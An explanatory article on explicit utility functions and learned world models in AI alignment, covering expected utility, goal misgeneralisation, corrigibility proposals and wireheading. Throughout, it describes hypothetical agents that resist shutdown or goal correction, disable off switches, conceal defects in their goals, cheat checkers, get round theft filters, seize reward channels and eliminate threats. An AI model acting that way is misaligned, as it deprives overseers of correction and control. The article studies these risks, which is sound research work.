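# Explicit utility functions for advanced AI, and the difficulty of writing one when the world model is learned

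## What is an explicit utility function, and what is a learned world model?

A utility function is a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use the idea mainly to describe or criticise choices. In an AI system, an explicit utility function is a formula or program, stored separately from the rest of the system, that the system runs to choose its actions. Some AI safety researchers like this design because people can read a written goal, argue over it and change it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that for alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want, "we may desire a modular and user-specifiable utility function".

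Someone who writes a chess program can give it a utility function that refers to the king, because they defined the king in the code. An agent that works in the physical world has to learn most of what it knows about that world, and its designers write the utility function before it has done so. This makes the function hard to write, because it must refer to things, such as a person or an illness, that the agent does not yet represent.

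### Expected utility

An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring about. Expected utility theory deals with this by averaging. For an action A, take each outcome o, multiply its utility by the probability that A leads to it, and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The rule is to choose the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, staying dry without it has utility 10, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

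If the three outcomes keep their order but their utilities change to 4 for dry and encumbered, 8 for dry and free, and 2 for wet, then taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. Anyone who writes a utility function for use under uncertainty therefore has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities right, as well as the ranking. They can freely choose only the zero point and unit, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes a decision.

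### An agent in three parts

An agent that applies this rule needs a world model, which represents the state of the world and predicts the results of actions; a utility function, which scores the predicted results; and a planner, which searches for the actions that score best. One decision by a pizza-delivery drone illustrates these parts. The example comes from *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians.

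The drone's camera and positioning system give it only a partial observation of the world, so it maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. To update this belief, the world model uses the old belief to predict the state of the world after the drone's last action, then corrects the prediction using the new observation. Next, the planner proposes plans, such as flying over the river or along the road. The world model simulates each plan many times because wind and traffic are uncertain, and the utility function assigns each simulated future a number. Suppose it assigns 1 if the pizza reaches the customer and 0 if not, and the pizza arrives in 90 of 100 simulated flights over the river and 97 of 100 along the road. The average utilities are 0.90 and 0.97, so the drone sets off along the road. After a moment, it takes a new observation and repeats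 the cycle.

Because the utility function and the world model are separate, either can go wrong on its own. Levine observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A drone with a harmless goal is still unsafe if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic.

The design also requires the utility function to return a sensible number for any future the planner can propose, including futures unlike anything its designers had in mind. This is one reason some researchers expect that the function will have to be a trained network too.

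### Fitted functions, rewards and values

Much writing on the subject uses "utility function" to mean something that no part of the agent computes. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and set four conditions on its preferences. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Small changes in the probabilities do not abruptly reverse its preferences (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery into both options in the same proportion does not change which one it prefers (independence). They proved that for any such agent there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. Leonard Savage later did this without assuming known probabilities. He recovered both the agent's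 probabilities and its utilities from its preferences among acts alone, given some strong assumptions about which acts exist.

These are representation theorems, which establish that a function matching the choices exists, but not how the choices were produced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have objected that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one, since quite different representations can fit the same behaviour. A commenter on the online forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* makes a similar objection in engineering terms, and argues that an agent can act as if it first estimated probabilities and then maximised expected utility without containing separate modules for the two jobs.

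Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, show how wide the gap can be. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing from a set of 500, and fitted a utility function to the answers. They represented the utility of each outcome as a bell curve, so the probability that a language model picks x over y depends on the distance between the two averages relative to the combined spread. The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular (x over y, y over z, and z over x) fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models have value systems that guide what they do.

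Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested that last step. Their fitted functions for seven models predicted, on average, 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then gave each model a writing task, framed as a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Language-model judges that could not see the offer favoured the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Entries written after a direct plea for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models could do better work. Plainly harmful prizes made the work worse, so the choice of prize could affect it. The fitted functions predicted one kind of choice very well but did not detectably predict how hard the models worked. This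 gap cannot arise with an explicit function, because the planner uses the function at every decision, although a weak planner or a mistaken world model can still spoil the result.

A reward is different again, because it is a number that the agent receives. In reinforcement learning, the standard way to train AI agents by trial and error, a process outside the agent scores what it does, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Hutter's AIXI, the best-known theoretical model of a general agent, treats reward as part of each observation and picks actions to maximize total reward over its lifetime. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI so that other utility functions can replace the reward sum. A reward arrives after the event, whereas an explicit utility function has to grade possible futures, most of which will never happen. Writing a reward also doesn't amount to writing the agent's goal.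 As Levine notes, agents trained on a reward often do not end up pursuing it, especially in conditions that differ from training.

Finally, a value function forecasts how much reward or utility is still to come from a given situation. Wyeth and Hutter give a small example in which the action offering the larger immediate reward leads to a lower value. At every step, an agent can take an action that pays 1, or one that pays 2 but has an even chance of ending everything before the payment arrives. Later payments count for less, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action has a value of 1, while always taking the risky one has a value of only 2/3. Programs that play board games rely heavily on such forecasts. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead usually reaches a position where nobody has won yet, so it needs an estimate of who will. IBM's Deep Blue and DeepMind's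 Go program AlphaGo both had the fixed, known goal of winning, but Deep Blue made this estimate with hand-written rules and AlphaGo used a trained network.

Researchers dispute whether an advanced AI would come to behave like a utility maximiser whatever its builders intended. Those who think it would argue that agents with incoherent preferences can be exploited. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. It will pay a little for each swap and finish with the fruit it started with and less money. Levine suggests that competition may weed out such agents. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, answers that the theorems cited for this conclusion do not establish it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that preferences are complete,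 but an agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even after someone adds a dollar to the egg. No utility function represents such an agent. If it can foresee the trades on offer, it can still avoid exploitation by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. AI Impacts sees some pressure towards coherence, of unknown strength, and points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence alone rules out very little. Engineers could build an agent around an explicit utility function even if no other agent would ever drift towards having one, and the question here is whether they should and whether they can.

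### Chess and the physical world

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes world models as internal simulators that learn the structure and dynamics of an environment. It also acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition, and that people apply the term to anything from video generators to robots' planning systems. In an agent with a utility function, the world model has a fairly specific job. It estimates the current state of the environment from the agent's observations so far, then uses that estimate to predict what will follow from a possible action.

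A chess program doesn't need to learn a world model, because the rules list every piece and square, specify exactly how each move changes the position, and define checkmate in the same terms. A programmer who enters the rules supplies both the world model and the goal. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, places chess among the environments that designers know completely. He argues that when designers know nothing about an environment, no one can define a utility function over the agent's model of it. The physical world falls between these extremes. Designers know a good deal about it, such as that it contains people, businesses and pollutants, but it is too complex and changes too much for anyone to program a full model by hand. The agent therefore has to learn its model, and the designers have to define the goal using only what they knew beforehand.

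A latent variable is a quantity in the model that the agent infers but never observes directly. Suppose a man has an infection that gives him a cough and a temperature of 39 degrees. The agent can observe the cough and the thermometer reading but not the infection, and a model that predicts well will probably need some quantity that plays the same role in its predictions. Much of what people care about is latent in this way. A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it can represent. A chess program's ontology consists of squares, pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts about things like castling, all chosen by its author. A learned model gets its ontology from training. The Shanghai team regards that training as compression, in which the model keeps only part of what the sensors deliver, and expects practical systems to settle at various points between broad, meaningful abstractions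 and fine physical detail. Nobody decides in advance that the model will keep a quantity for a person's health, or that such a quantity will be labeled.

Hibbard gives a sample goal that has this problem: "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise." As a utility function it is very simple. Since the only scores are 1 and 0, the expected utility of an action is the probability that John Smith will be healthy if the agent takes it, so a treatment that gives him a 0.8 chance beats one that gives him 0.7. But the designers write the goal before the agent has observed John Smith, and his health is a latent variable in a model that does not exist yet. Hibbard proposes that the agent learn its model first and then bind the description to it by finding the structures in the model that correspond to "John Smith" and "healthy". He allows that a real agent would need far more detailed descriptions.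 In chess the programmer does the binding while writing the rules, but for John Smith an algorithm has to do it later, inside a model that no one designed.

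## Why would an explicit utility function make an advanced AI safer?

The safety case for an explicit utility function rests on four claims. First, people can read a written goal and dispute it before an AI acts on it. Second, the AI will pursue that goal rather than one it picked up in training. Third, anyone who has read the goal will know what the AI is going to do. Fourth, designers can correct a wrong goal without rebuilding the whole system, and can prove things about the rest of the system separately. All four assume that the binding has worked, so that "John Smith" and "healthy" refer to the right structures in the learned world model. Even then, some of the claims are much stronger than others.

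### Reading and disputing a goal

Health services in several countries already use an explicit utility function, which gives some idea of what people do with one they can read. Its unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Full health has a weight of 1 and death has a weight of 0. Worse health has a weight in between, or below 0 if people consider the condition worse than death. To score a treatment, an analyst multiplies each year it gives by the weight for that year's health and adds up the results.

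Suppose one treatment gives a patient 10 years at a weight of 0.6, and another gives 7 years at a weight of 0.9. The longer life scores 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 and the healthier one 7 × 0.9 = 6.3, so the function ranks the healthier one higher. Anyone who disagrees can identify the number they dispute and calculate how much it would have to change to reverse the choice. If they think 0.6 is too low for the condition in question, the weight would have to exceed 0.63, because the two treatments tie when 10 × w = 6.3. The choice also flips if the second weight falls below about 0.857, because 7 × 0.857 is roughly 6.0.

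Varying the utilities to see whether the decision changes is called sensitivity analysis. Two doctors who disagree over whether the first weight should be 0.55 or 0.60 don't need to settle it, because they would choose the healthier life either way. If they disagree over 0.60 and 0.65, they need better evidence, because the choice depends on which is right.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on medicines, has just been through a large exercise of this kind. Its weights come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on which people rate five aspects of their health, such as mobility and pain. The old version had three levels for each aspect, giving 243 possible health states, which NICE valued with data from the early 1990s. The new version has five levels and 3,125 states. *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Nevega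 Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reran 39 past decisions with the new weights to examine how the change would affect NICE's appraisals. Cancer medicines came out as better value for money, and NICE describes the results for other medicines as mixed. The researchers chose the cases by hand, and NICE warns that the sample does not exactly mirror its workload.

NICE adopted the new weights in August 2026. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) describes the concerns of the British drug industry's trade body, which fears that patients will lose access to some medicines, particularly those that improve life without prolonging it. The trade body has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it could identify which treatments stood to lose, and why, because the weights are public.

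People trade some values against others even when they don't write down their utilities. Officials who decide whether to earthquake-proof a school have to weigh money against children's lives. Many refuse to put a figure on it, but they still make the trade when they approve or reject the budget, and those who avoid the figure tend to value the children's lives too low. An AI tool that makes such decisions will also contain somebody's utilities, whether or not anyone has discussed them.

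A written weight can still be wrong. Many sighted people give a very low score to a year without sight because they imagine having to relearn their whole lives. A function that uses their answers counts a year of a blind person's life for less than a year of a sighted person's, which many people would call an insult to the blind. People may also publish a more respectable function than the one they would act on.

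Words such as "health" or "teacher effectiveness" pose a more technical problem. Nobody can measure these things directly, so the function has to use a measurable proxy, such as students' ratings of a teacher. An agent that maximises the ratings may do little to improve the teaching. A reader who sees "effectiveness" in the formula can easily miss that it stands for ratings.

The claim that people can read and dispute a goal holds up well when the goal is a short function in familiar terms. With QALYs, it also helps that patients fill in the questionnaire and a committee interprets the result. In an AI with a learned world model, a reviewer would first have to find out what the variable bound to "health" tracks. A function that covered most of what people care about would also be far longer than a table of health weights.

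### Written goals and trained-in goals

Auditing a system's written goal helps little if the system pursues a different one. Whether it does depends on how the written formula is used. The pizza drone's planner runs the utility function on every simulated flight, so changing the function can change the route. In reinforcement learning, the formula only supplies the reward and is not part of the agent. After training, developers deploy the network without the formula, and the network keeps whatever tendencies earned high scores.

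The standard illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. But "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not favor one goal over the other.

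This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in situations unlike its training but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found examples in several kinds of deep-learning system and distinguished the problem from the more familiar one of a badly written goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its example of a badly written goal is an experiment in which AI systems whose answers were graded by people learned to persuade their graders without becoming more accurate. An explicit utility function doesn't protect against a badly written goal, since a planner will pursue a bad formula as readily as a good one. It is meant to ensure that the agent pursues the formula it was given.

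*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how wide that gap can be in trained agents. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in an eight-by-eight maze. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. They trained twelve agents on one goal each, then retrained copies of each on a second goal, which produced another 96 agents. Next, they put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

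These agents had fairly orderly preferences between objects, although no one had ever rewarded them for choosing between two. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to fit a score for each object. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents trained in two rounds still favoured features of their first goal even when the second goal lacked them, and swapping the order of the rounds could change their final preferences considerably.

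These are toy mazes, but developers also train today's leading AI systems in several stages, some of which are meant to instil values. More encouragingly, Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, with good accuracy even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. If that works for larger systems, developers may learn to predict the goals that training produces. They would still have to find a training history that produces the goal they want, whereas the author of an explicit utility function can write the goal directly.

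Rewarding good behaviour leaves much open about what kind of mind training produces. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) illustrates this with several imagined cases in which two different minds would behave identically throughout training. In one, an AI learns to solve puzzles and gets a low reward whenever it hacks the program that checks its solutions. Training might give it an aversion to cheating, or it might give it the false belief that hacking never works, in which case it will start to cheat once it learns that hacking can work. Another AI learns to make money and gets a penalty for stealing. It may end up with the goal of making money plus a separate filter that blocks actions resembling theft, and later get round the filter by hiring someone else to steal. A third runs a factory, where influence over the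 employees is useful, and comes to value power over people for its own sake.

An explicit utility function keeps an AI's goals separate from its beliefs, so either can be corrected without changing the other. Barnett and Gillen accept this and describe a maximiser in which one module predicts the outcome of every action and another scores each outcome, but they do not think such a design is realistic.

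The forum post *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function* generalizes this doubt. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most of what people can.) The author argues that computers do exactly what they are programmed to do only in the sense that they execute machine instructions, and no machine instruction means "carry out plans that lead to a future where cancer is cured". In reinforcement learning, developers choose the goal of the training process, but the process may produce agents that follow fixed routines or pursue a substitute goal. Developers may also reward curiosity, because outside rewards are too rare to teach hard tasks, and an agent may come to pursue discovery for its own sake. The author therefore expects early AGIs to have a jumble of conflicting desires, and thinks researchers should study how training shapes those desires before they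 look for the perfect utility function.

One commenter replied that if you had an accurate model of the world that you could interpret, you could use it to work out the consequences of each action, define utility in terms of those consequences, and choose the actions that score highest. The commenter admitted that getting such a model, interpreting it and searching over it are all hard, but thought people would only need to find or build a small set of everyday variables inside the model, perhaps with special work for each. Another commenter doubted that anyone would manage this before AGI arrived. Neither disputed that the method would work with a suitable model.

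The claim that an AI pursues its utility function as written is true of an agent whose planner calls the function at every decision, but false of a network that developers merely trained on it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun relies on this fact when he calls designs of the first kind safe by construction. These designs can still lose that benefit. If a trained network proposes the plans, the agent can't choose a good plan that the network never proposes, so the network's habits will influence what the agent does. And if the scoring function is itself a trained network, it can misgeneralise like any other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a better world model, which would normally improve such an agent's behaviour, will make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal if its scores are systematically biased.

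### From the function to the behaviour

A beginner can learn what checkmate is in a minute but still be unable to predict a strong chess program's next move. Anyone who could predict all its moves wouldn't need the program. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the same point about any system smarter than the person studying it. People can reason about such a system only in the abstract, just as they may be confident that a chess program will win without knowing how.

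In chess that is usually enough, because how the program wins affects nothing except the pieces. In the physical world, how a system reaches a goal can matter more than the goal. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary search had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The search found a circuit that met the written criterion by using tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers. A search in a simulated circuit that included only the features the designers thought relevant would never have found this solution.

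In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a research team that asks an AI for a way to cure Parkinson's disease. The AI might rent computers and search through possible remedies, or it might fill the countryside with robotic laboratories and wreck the biosphere. The team would like to write "find a cure without doing anything drastic", but Taylor and colleagues report that attempts to formalise such goals usually turn out, on inspection, to reward something unintended. They add that a more capable system can make matters worse because it is better at finding loopholes. But if people can find the flaw by inspecting the function, then reading it is worthwhile.

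Omissions cause much of the trouble, because a utility function gives the planner no reason to protect features of the world that the function leaves out. Suppose the drone's route along the road succeeds 97% of the time, and a very low flight over a school playground would succeed 98% of the time. If the function scores 1 for delivery and 0 for failure, the planner chooses the playground route, because the function subtracts nothing for frightened or injured children. A reader could easily approve this formula, since nothing in it refers to playgrounds.

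Some of these unwritten consequences may be much the same for nearly every goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off if it were capable enough, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire more matter, energy and computing time, because these help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee would likewise have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. The claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful is called instrumental convergence.

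The coffee robot also shows why nobody can predict such behaviour from the utility function alone: it also depends on probabilities the robot has learned. Suppose coffee on time scores 1, slightly late coffee scores 0.95 and no coffee scores 0. The robot can go straight to the kitchen, or it can first disable its off switch, which makes the coffee late but certain. If its world model gives a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, going straight there has an expected utility of 0.99 and disabling the switch only 0.95, so it leaves the switch alone. With the same utility function but a 10% chance of being switched off, going straight there is worth only 0.90, so it disables the switch.

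Philosophers have recently asked how far instrumental convergence goes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot say which options would give an agent more power without knowing something about its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that the case for power-seeking AI as a threat to human existence requires a strong form of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one, including the mathematical theorems about power-seeking. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers agents whose desires are chosen at random and finds that rationality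 still biases them towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance.

These results weaken the idea that every capable agent will grab resources whatever its goal, but they do not show that any particular agent won't. An engineer with a written utility function has to worry about only one agent with one goal, and is in a better position than Tarsney's general theory assumes because they can read that final goal. Combining it with the world model's probabilities allows the kind of calculation that the coffee robot needed.

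Reading the function therefore tells people what the agent will count as success, but not how it will go about succeeding. Because the utility function has to return a number for any future, reviewers can also invent futures and check how it scores them. If it gives a 1 to a future in which the pizza arrives but the drone has knocked a cyclist off the road, they have found a flaw before the drone flies. To learn the same about a trained network, they would have to set up a situation in which it might make the same trade-off and watch what it does. Reviewers can only test the futures they think of, though, and a powerful planner will search through many more than they can.

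### Changing the goal, and proofs about the planner

An AI system should be easier to study if its goal is separate from the rest of it, because researchers can then investigate whether the rest works without deciding what the goal should be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, organised its technical agenda this way. Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote the agenda, divide the work into three parts: designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, finding out how to specify good goals, and making the agent tolerant of its programmers' mistakes.

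Soares and Fallenstein argue that tests alone can never justify trust in a system smarter than people, because it may come up with strategies that no tester imagined. Its builders would also need a formal account of what problem the system is supposed to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. They compare this with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game because, unlike the steps of a calculation, one move does not necessarily follow from another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that examines the tree of all possible moves and works backwards from the ends. No computer can search the full tree, but the description explains what practical programs approximate. A similar description of an ideal agent would apply to any utility function. For example, someone could prove that a planner always returns the best-scoring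 plan of those it has examined, and the proof would still hold if the goal changed completely.

That theorem is modest, and attempts to prove stronger ones ran into difficulties. A real agent is part of the world it models, but the standard theory places it outside. A real agent also cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. It may build a successor more intelligent than itself, and if it uses formal logic to check the successor's reasoning, results related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent it from simply assuming that reasoning like its own is sound. Soares and Fallenstein listed these as open problems in 2014. They also called a full machine-readable statement of what operators intend "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and expected that agents would have to learn what to value. Their agenda therefore supports separating the goal from the planner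 much more than it supports writing the goal out.

An operator can change the goal by replacing a file, which looks simpler than proving things about the planner. This is easy while the system is switched off, but a capable agent that is running may resist the change. Suppose an agent runs a delivery business, and its utility function counts the pizzas that reach customers. It expects to deliver 100 a day. The managers plan to add a penalty for noise, after which it would deliver only 80. The agent judges the edit by its current function, which ignores noise, so the edit looks like a loss of 20 pizzas a day. Any plan that prevents the edit and loses fewer than 20 pizzas a day will score better than cooperation. Taylor and colleagues observe that an agent in this position has a reason to conceal any defect in its goal, because people who discover the defect will want to repair it.

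This incentive to preserve a goal is arguably stronger in an explicit maximiser than in networks with less clearly defined goals, because the maximiser applies its utility function to every plan, including plans to modify itself. Omohundro thinks that any system able to reason about its own future will eventually write out its goals clearly, so that later modifications to itself continue to serve them. If he is right, advanced AI will end up with explicit utility functions whatever its designers do, and the designers can only choose whether to write the initial version themselves.

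Omohundro allows exceptions. An agent might have a strange utility function that refers to its own stored contents, so that changing the contents raises the score. It might save space by deleting parts of a very large function that it never expects to use. Or it might give itself a desire to retaliate and show this to its rivals, since a threat it would carry out may deter them. Each of these changes scores well under the agent's current function, but an operator who wants to correct a mistake can seldom count on the correction doing so.

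*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects the idea that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. On its account, rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't violate this requirement. This may be right about rationality, but it is less reassuring about a machine that chooses by expected utility, because the machine evaluates the change beforehand with its old utility function, which gives the change a low score. In the delivery example, the incentive to preserve the goal follows from this calculation, whether or not abandoning the goal would be irrational. Gallow's analysis also finds a bias towards preserving desires, even when the desires are random.

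Several proposals try to remove the agent's incentive to resist the edit. Under Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference", the designers add 20 to the agent's score if the edit goes ahead. Both futures are then worth 100, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the edit. Soares and Fallenstein call this a partial solution. An agent that is indifferent to the edit also has no reason to maintain the editing mechanism. They see even less promise in penalties for deception or manipulation, since the agent would still have a reason to resist and would look for ways to do so that the definitions don't cover.

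Russell proposes making the agent uncertain about its goal. His slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), illustrate this with a game in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 chance to its plan being worth 10 to the person and a 0.4 chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by letting the person decide whether to switch it off, but it would gain nothing if it were sure the plan was worth 10.

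The result depends on the person knowing better than the robot. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. Soares and Fallenstein raise a deeper objection to designs of this type. Uncertainty about its goal makes the agent welcome correction about what people want, but the agent must have some fixed rule for learning this from what people do. If that rule is faulty, the agent will have the usual reasons to resist having it corrected.

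A less ambitious answer is to write smaller utility functions. Few explicit utility functions need to cover everything of ultimate value, including what people would conclude after long reflection, or be used by a powerful optimiser with no doubts about them, though people debating AI safety tend to picture that kind. A smaller function can score particular options without describing ultimate values. For example, a charity can write one that only compares its own projects, or one that sets how much a year of life matters for each species of animal it might help. Such functions can rest on an afternoon's guesswork or on thousands of hours of research, and a program can calculate a score when a choice comes up instead of fixing one for every possible outcome in advance. Many of them never control anything. An economist may write one to describe what a person seems to want, or to suggest what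 that person would want on reflection, and it becomes a machine's goal only if a program uses it to choose.

Critics of this approach say that a maximiser with a fixed goal is the most dangerous AI anyone could build, and that it would be foolish to make today's systems work that way when they don't already. The danger they describe comes from combining a broad goal, great optimising power and no allowance for error. A program that ranks fifty charity projects and then stops has no available plan that would affect its own utility function, so it gains nothing by protecting that function, and its users can change the weights whenever they like. Taylor and colleagues list a related research problem, mild optimisation, in which a system stops once it has achieved its goal reasonably well instead of trying to get the highest possible score. But the ranking program is safe largely because it can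 do so little. An AI that runs a company or a research laboratory has to weigh many such narrow scores against one another, over long periods and in situations that no one listed, and whatever it uses to weigh them is again a broad utility function.

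## What should the utility function take as its input?

Ideally, an agent would compute its utility function, whether broad or narrow, from the actual state of the world, but no agent has direct access to that state. An agent has a record of its actions and observations, and a world model that infers the state of the world from that record. Designers can therefore define the function over observations, such as camera images and instrument readings, or over the inferred state. If the goal is John Smith's health, a function over observations scores the camera's image of him, while a function over the inferred state scores the model's estimate of his health.

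### Scoring what the agent observes

A function of observations looks easier to write, because the designers choose the sensors and know the data format before the agent learns anything. Suppose a care robot scores 1 at each moment when its camera shows John Smith looking well, and 0 otherwise. When he goes out to the shops, the score falls to 0, although he is as healthy as before. The robot also loses points whenever it turns away to fetch his medicine, so it does best by keeping him in the room and staring at him. Nothing that happens off camera affects the score. If someone fits a different camera, the function may stop working.

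The designers could let the function use the whole record of observations, so that John still counts as healthy if he looked healthy when he left. They would then need rules for how long he keeps counting as healthy, and for what a cough this morning implies about this evening. Those rules would amount to a world model written by hand inside the utility function.

A worse problem is that the agent can change its observations without changing what they are meant to measure. The robot could hold a photograph of a healthy John Smith in front of its lens. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They point out that people do something similar with virtual-reality headsets.

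In 2011 Ring and Orseau analysed such tricks in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent sends the box a small program, which the box runs on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. The agent can leave its observations alone or replace them with anything it likes.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward is part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on P, the probability it assigns to the box existing, and on r, the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, even if the agent would get nothing in a world without a box. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect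 reward in any world without a box. The first exceeds the second when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that can honestly earn 0.6 will use the box once it is about 71% sure that the box exists, and an agent that can earn 0.9 will do so at about 91%. These thresholds rest on worst-case assumptions about the box, so the agent may well start using it when less sure. The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to find the box, after which further tests can push P close to 1.

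AIXI is an agent of this type. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how it treats every computable combination of environment and reward function as a hypothesis, giving simpler ones exponentially more weight at the start. It then favours the hypotheses that best predict its inputs, including the numbers on its reward channel. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever AIXI cleans a room. "Clean rooms bring reward" and "a pressed button brings reward" fit the record equally well until something presses the button in a dirty room. After that, only the second hypothesis survives, and AIXI has a reason to take over the button. More training would not help, since the second hypothesis is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would seize its reward channel, according to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*.

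This behaviour is often called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a bar to stimulate themselves and neglected to eat. Ring and Orseau argue that agents without a reward channel can do it too. They consider an agent whose goal is to observe a certain pattern, and whose utility from reaching the goal halves with each step it takes. If the agent can reach the goal honestly in ten steps or forge the pattern in three, it will try to use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. An agent that tries to predict its observations will also use the box, because it can use it to make them predictable. Of the four agents they examine, only one that seeks out surprising observations avoids constant use of the box, since it can learn little from a program it wrote itself. Hibbard considers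 that goal too specialised to be a general solution.

A wireheading agent may still be dangerous, because a reward-seeking agent needs to forge only its reward and can keep its other senses working. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can alter the agent's program. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its program intact, because it collects the full reward for as long as the program survives. They suggest that an agent with a goal defined over observations might first look for a safe place to use the delusion box, and might make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

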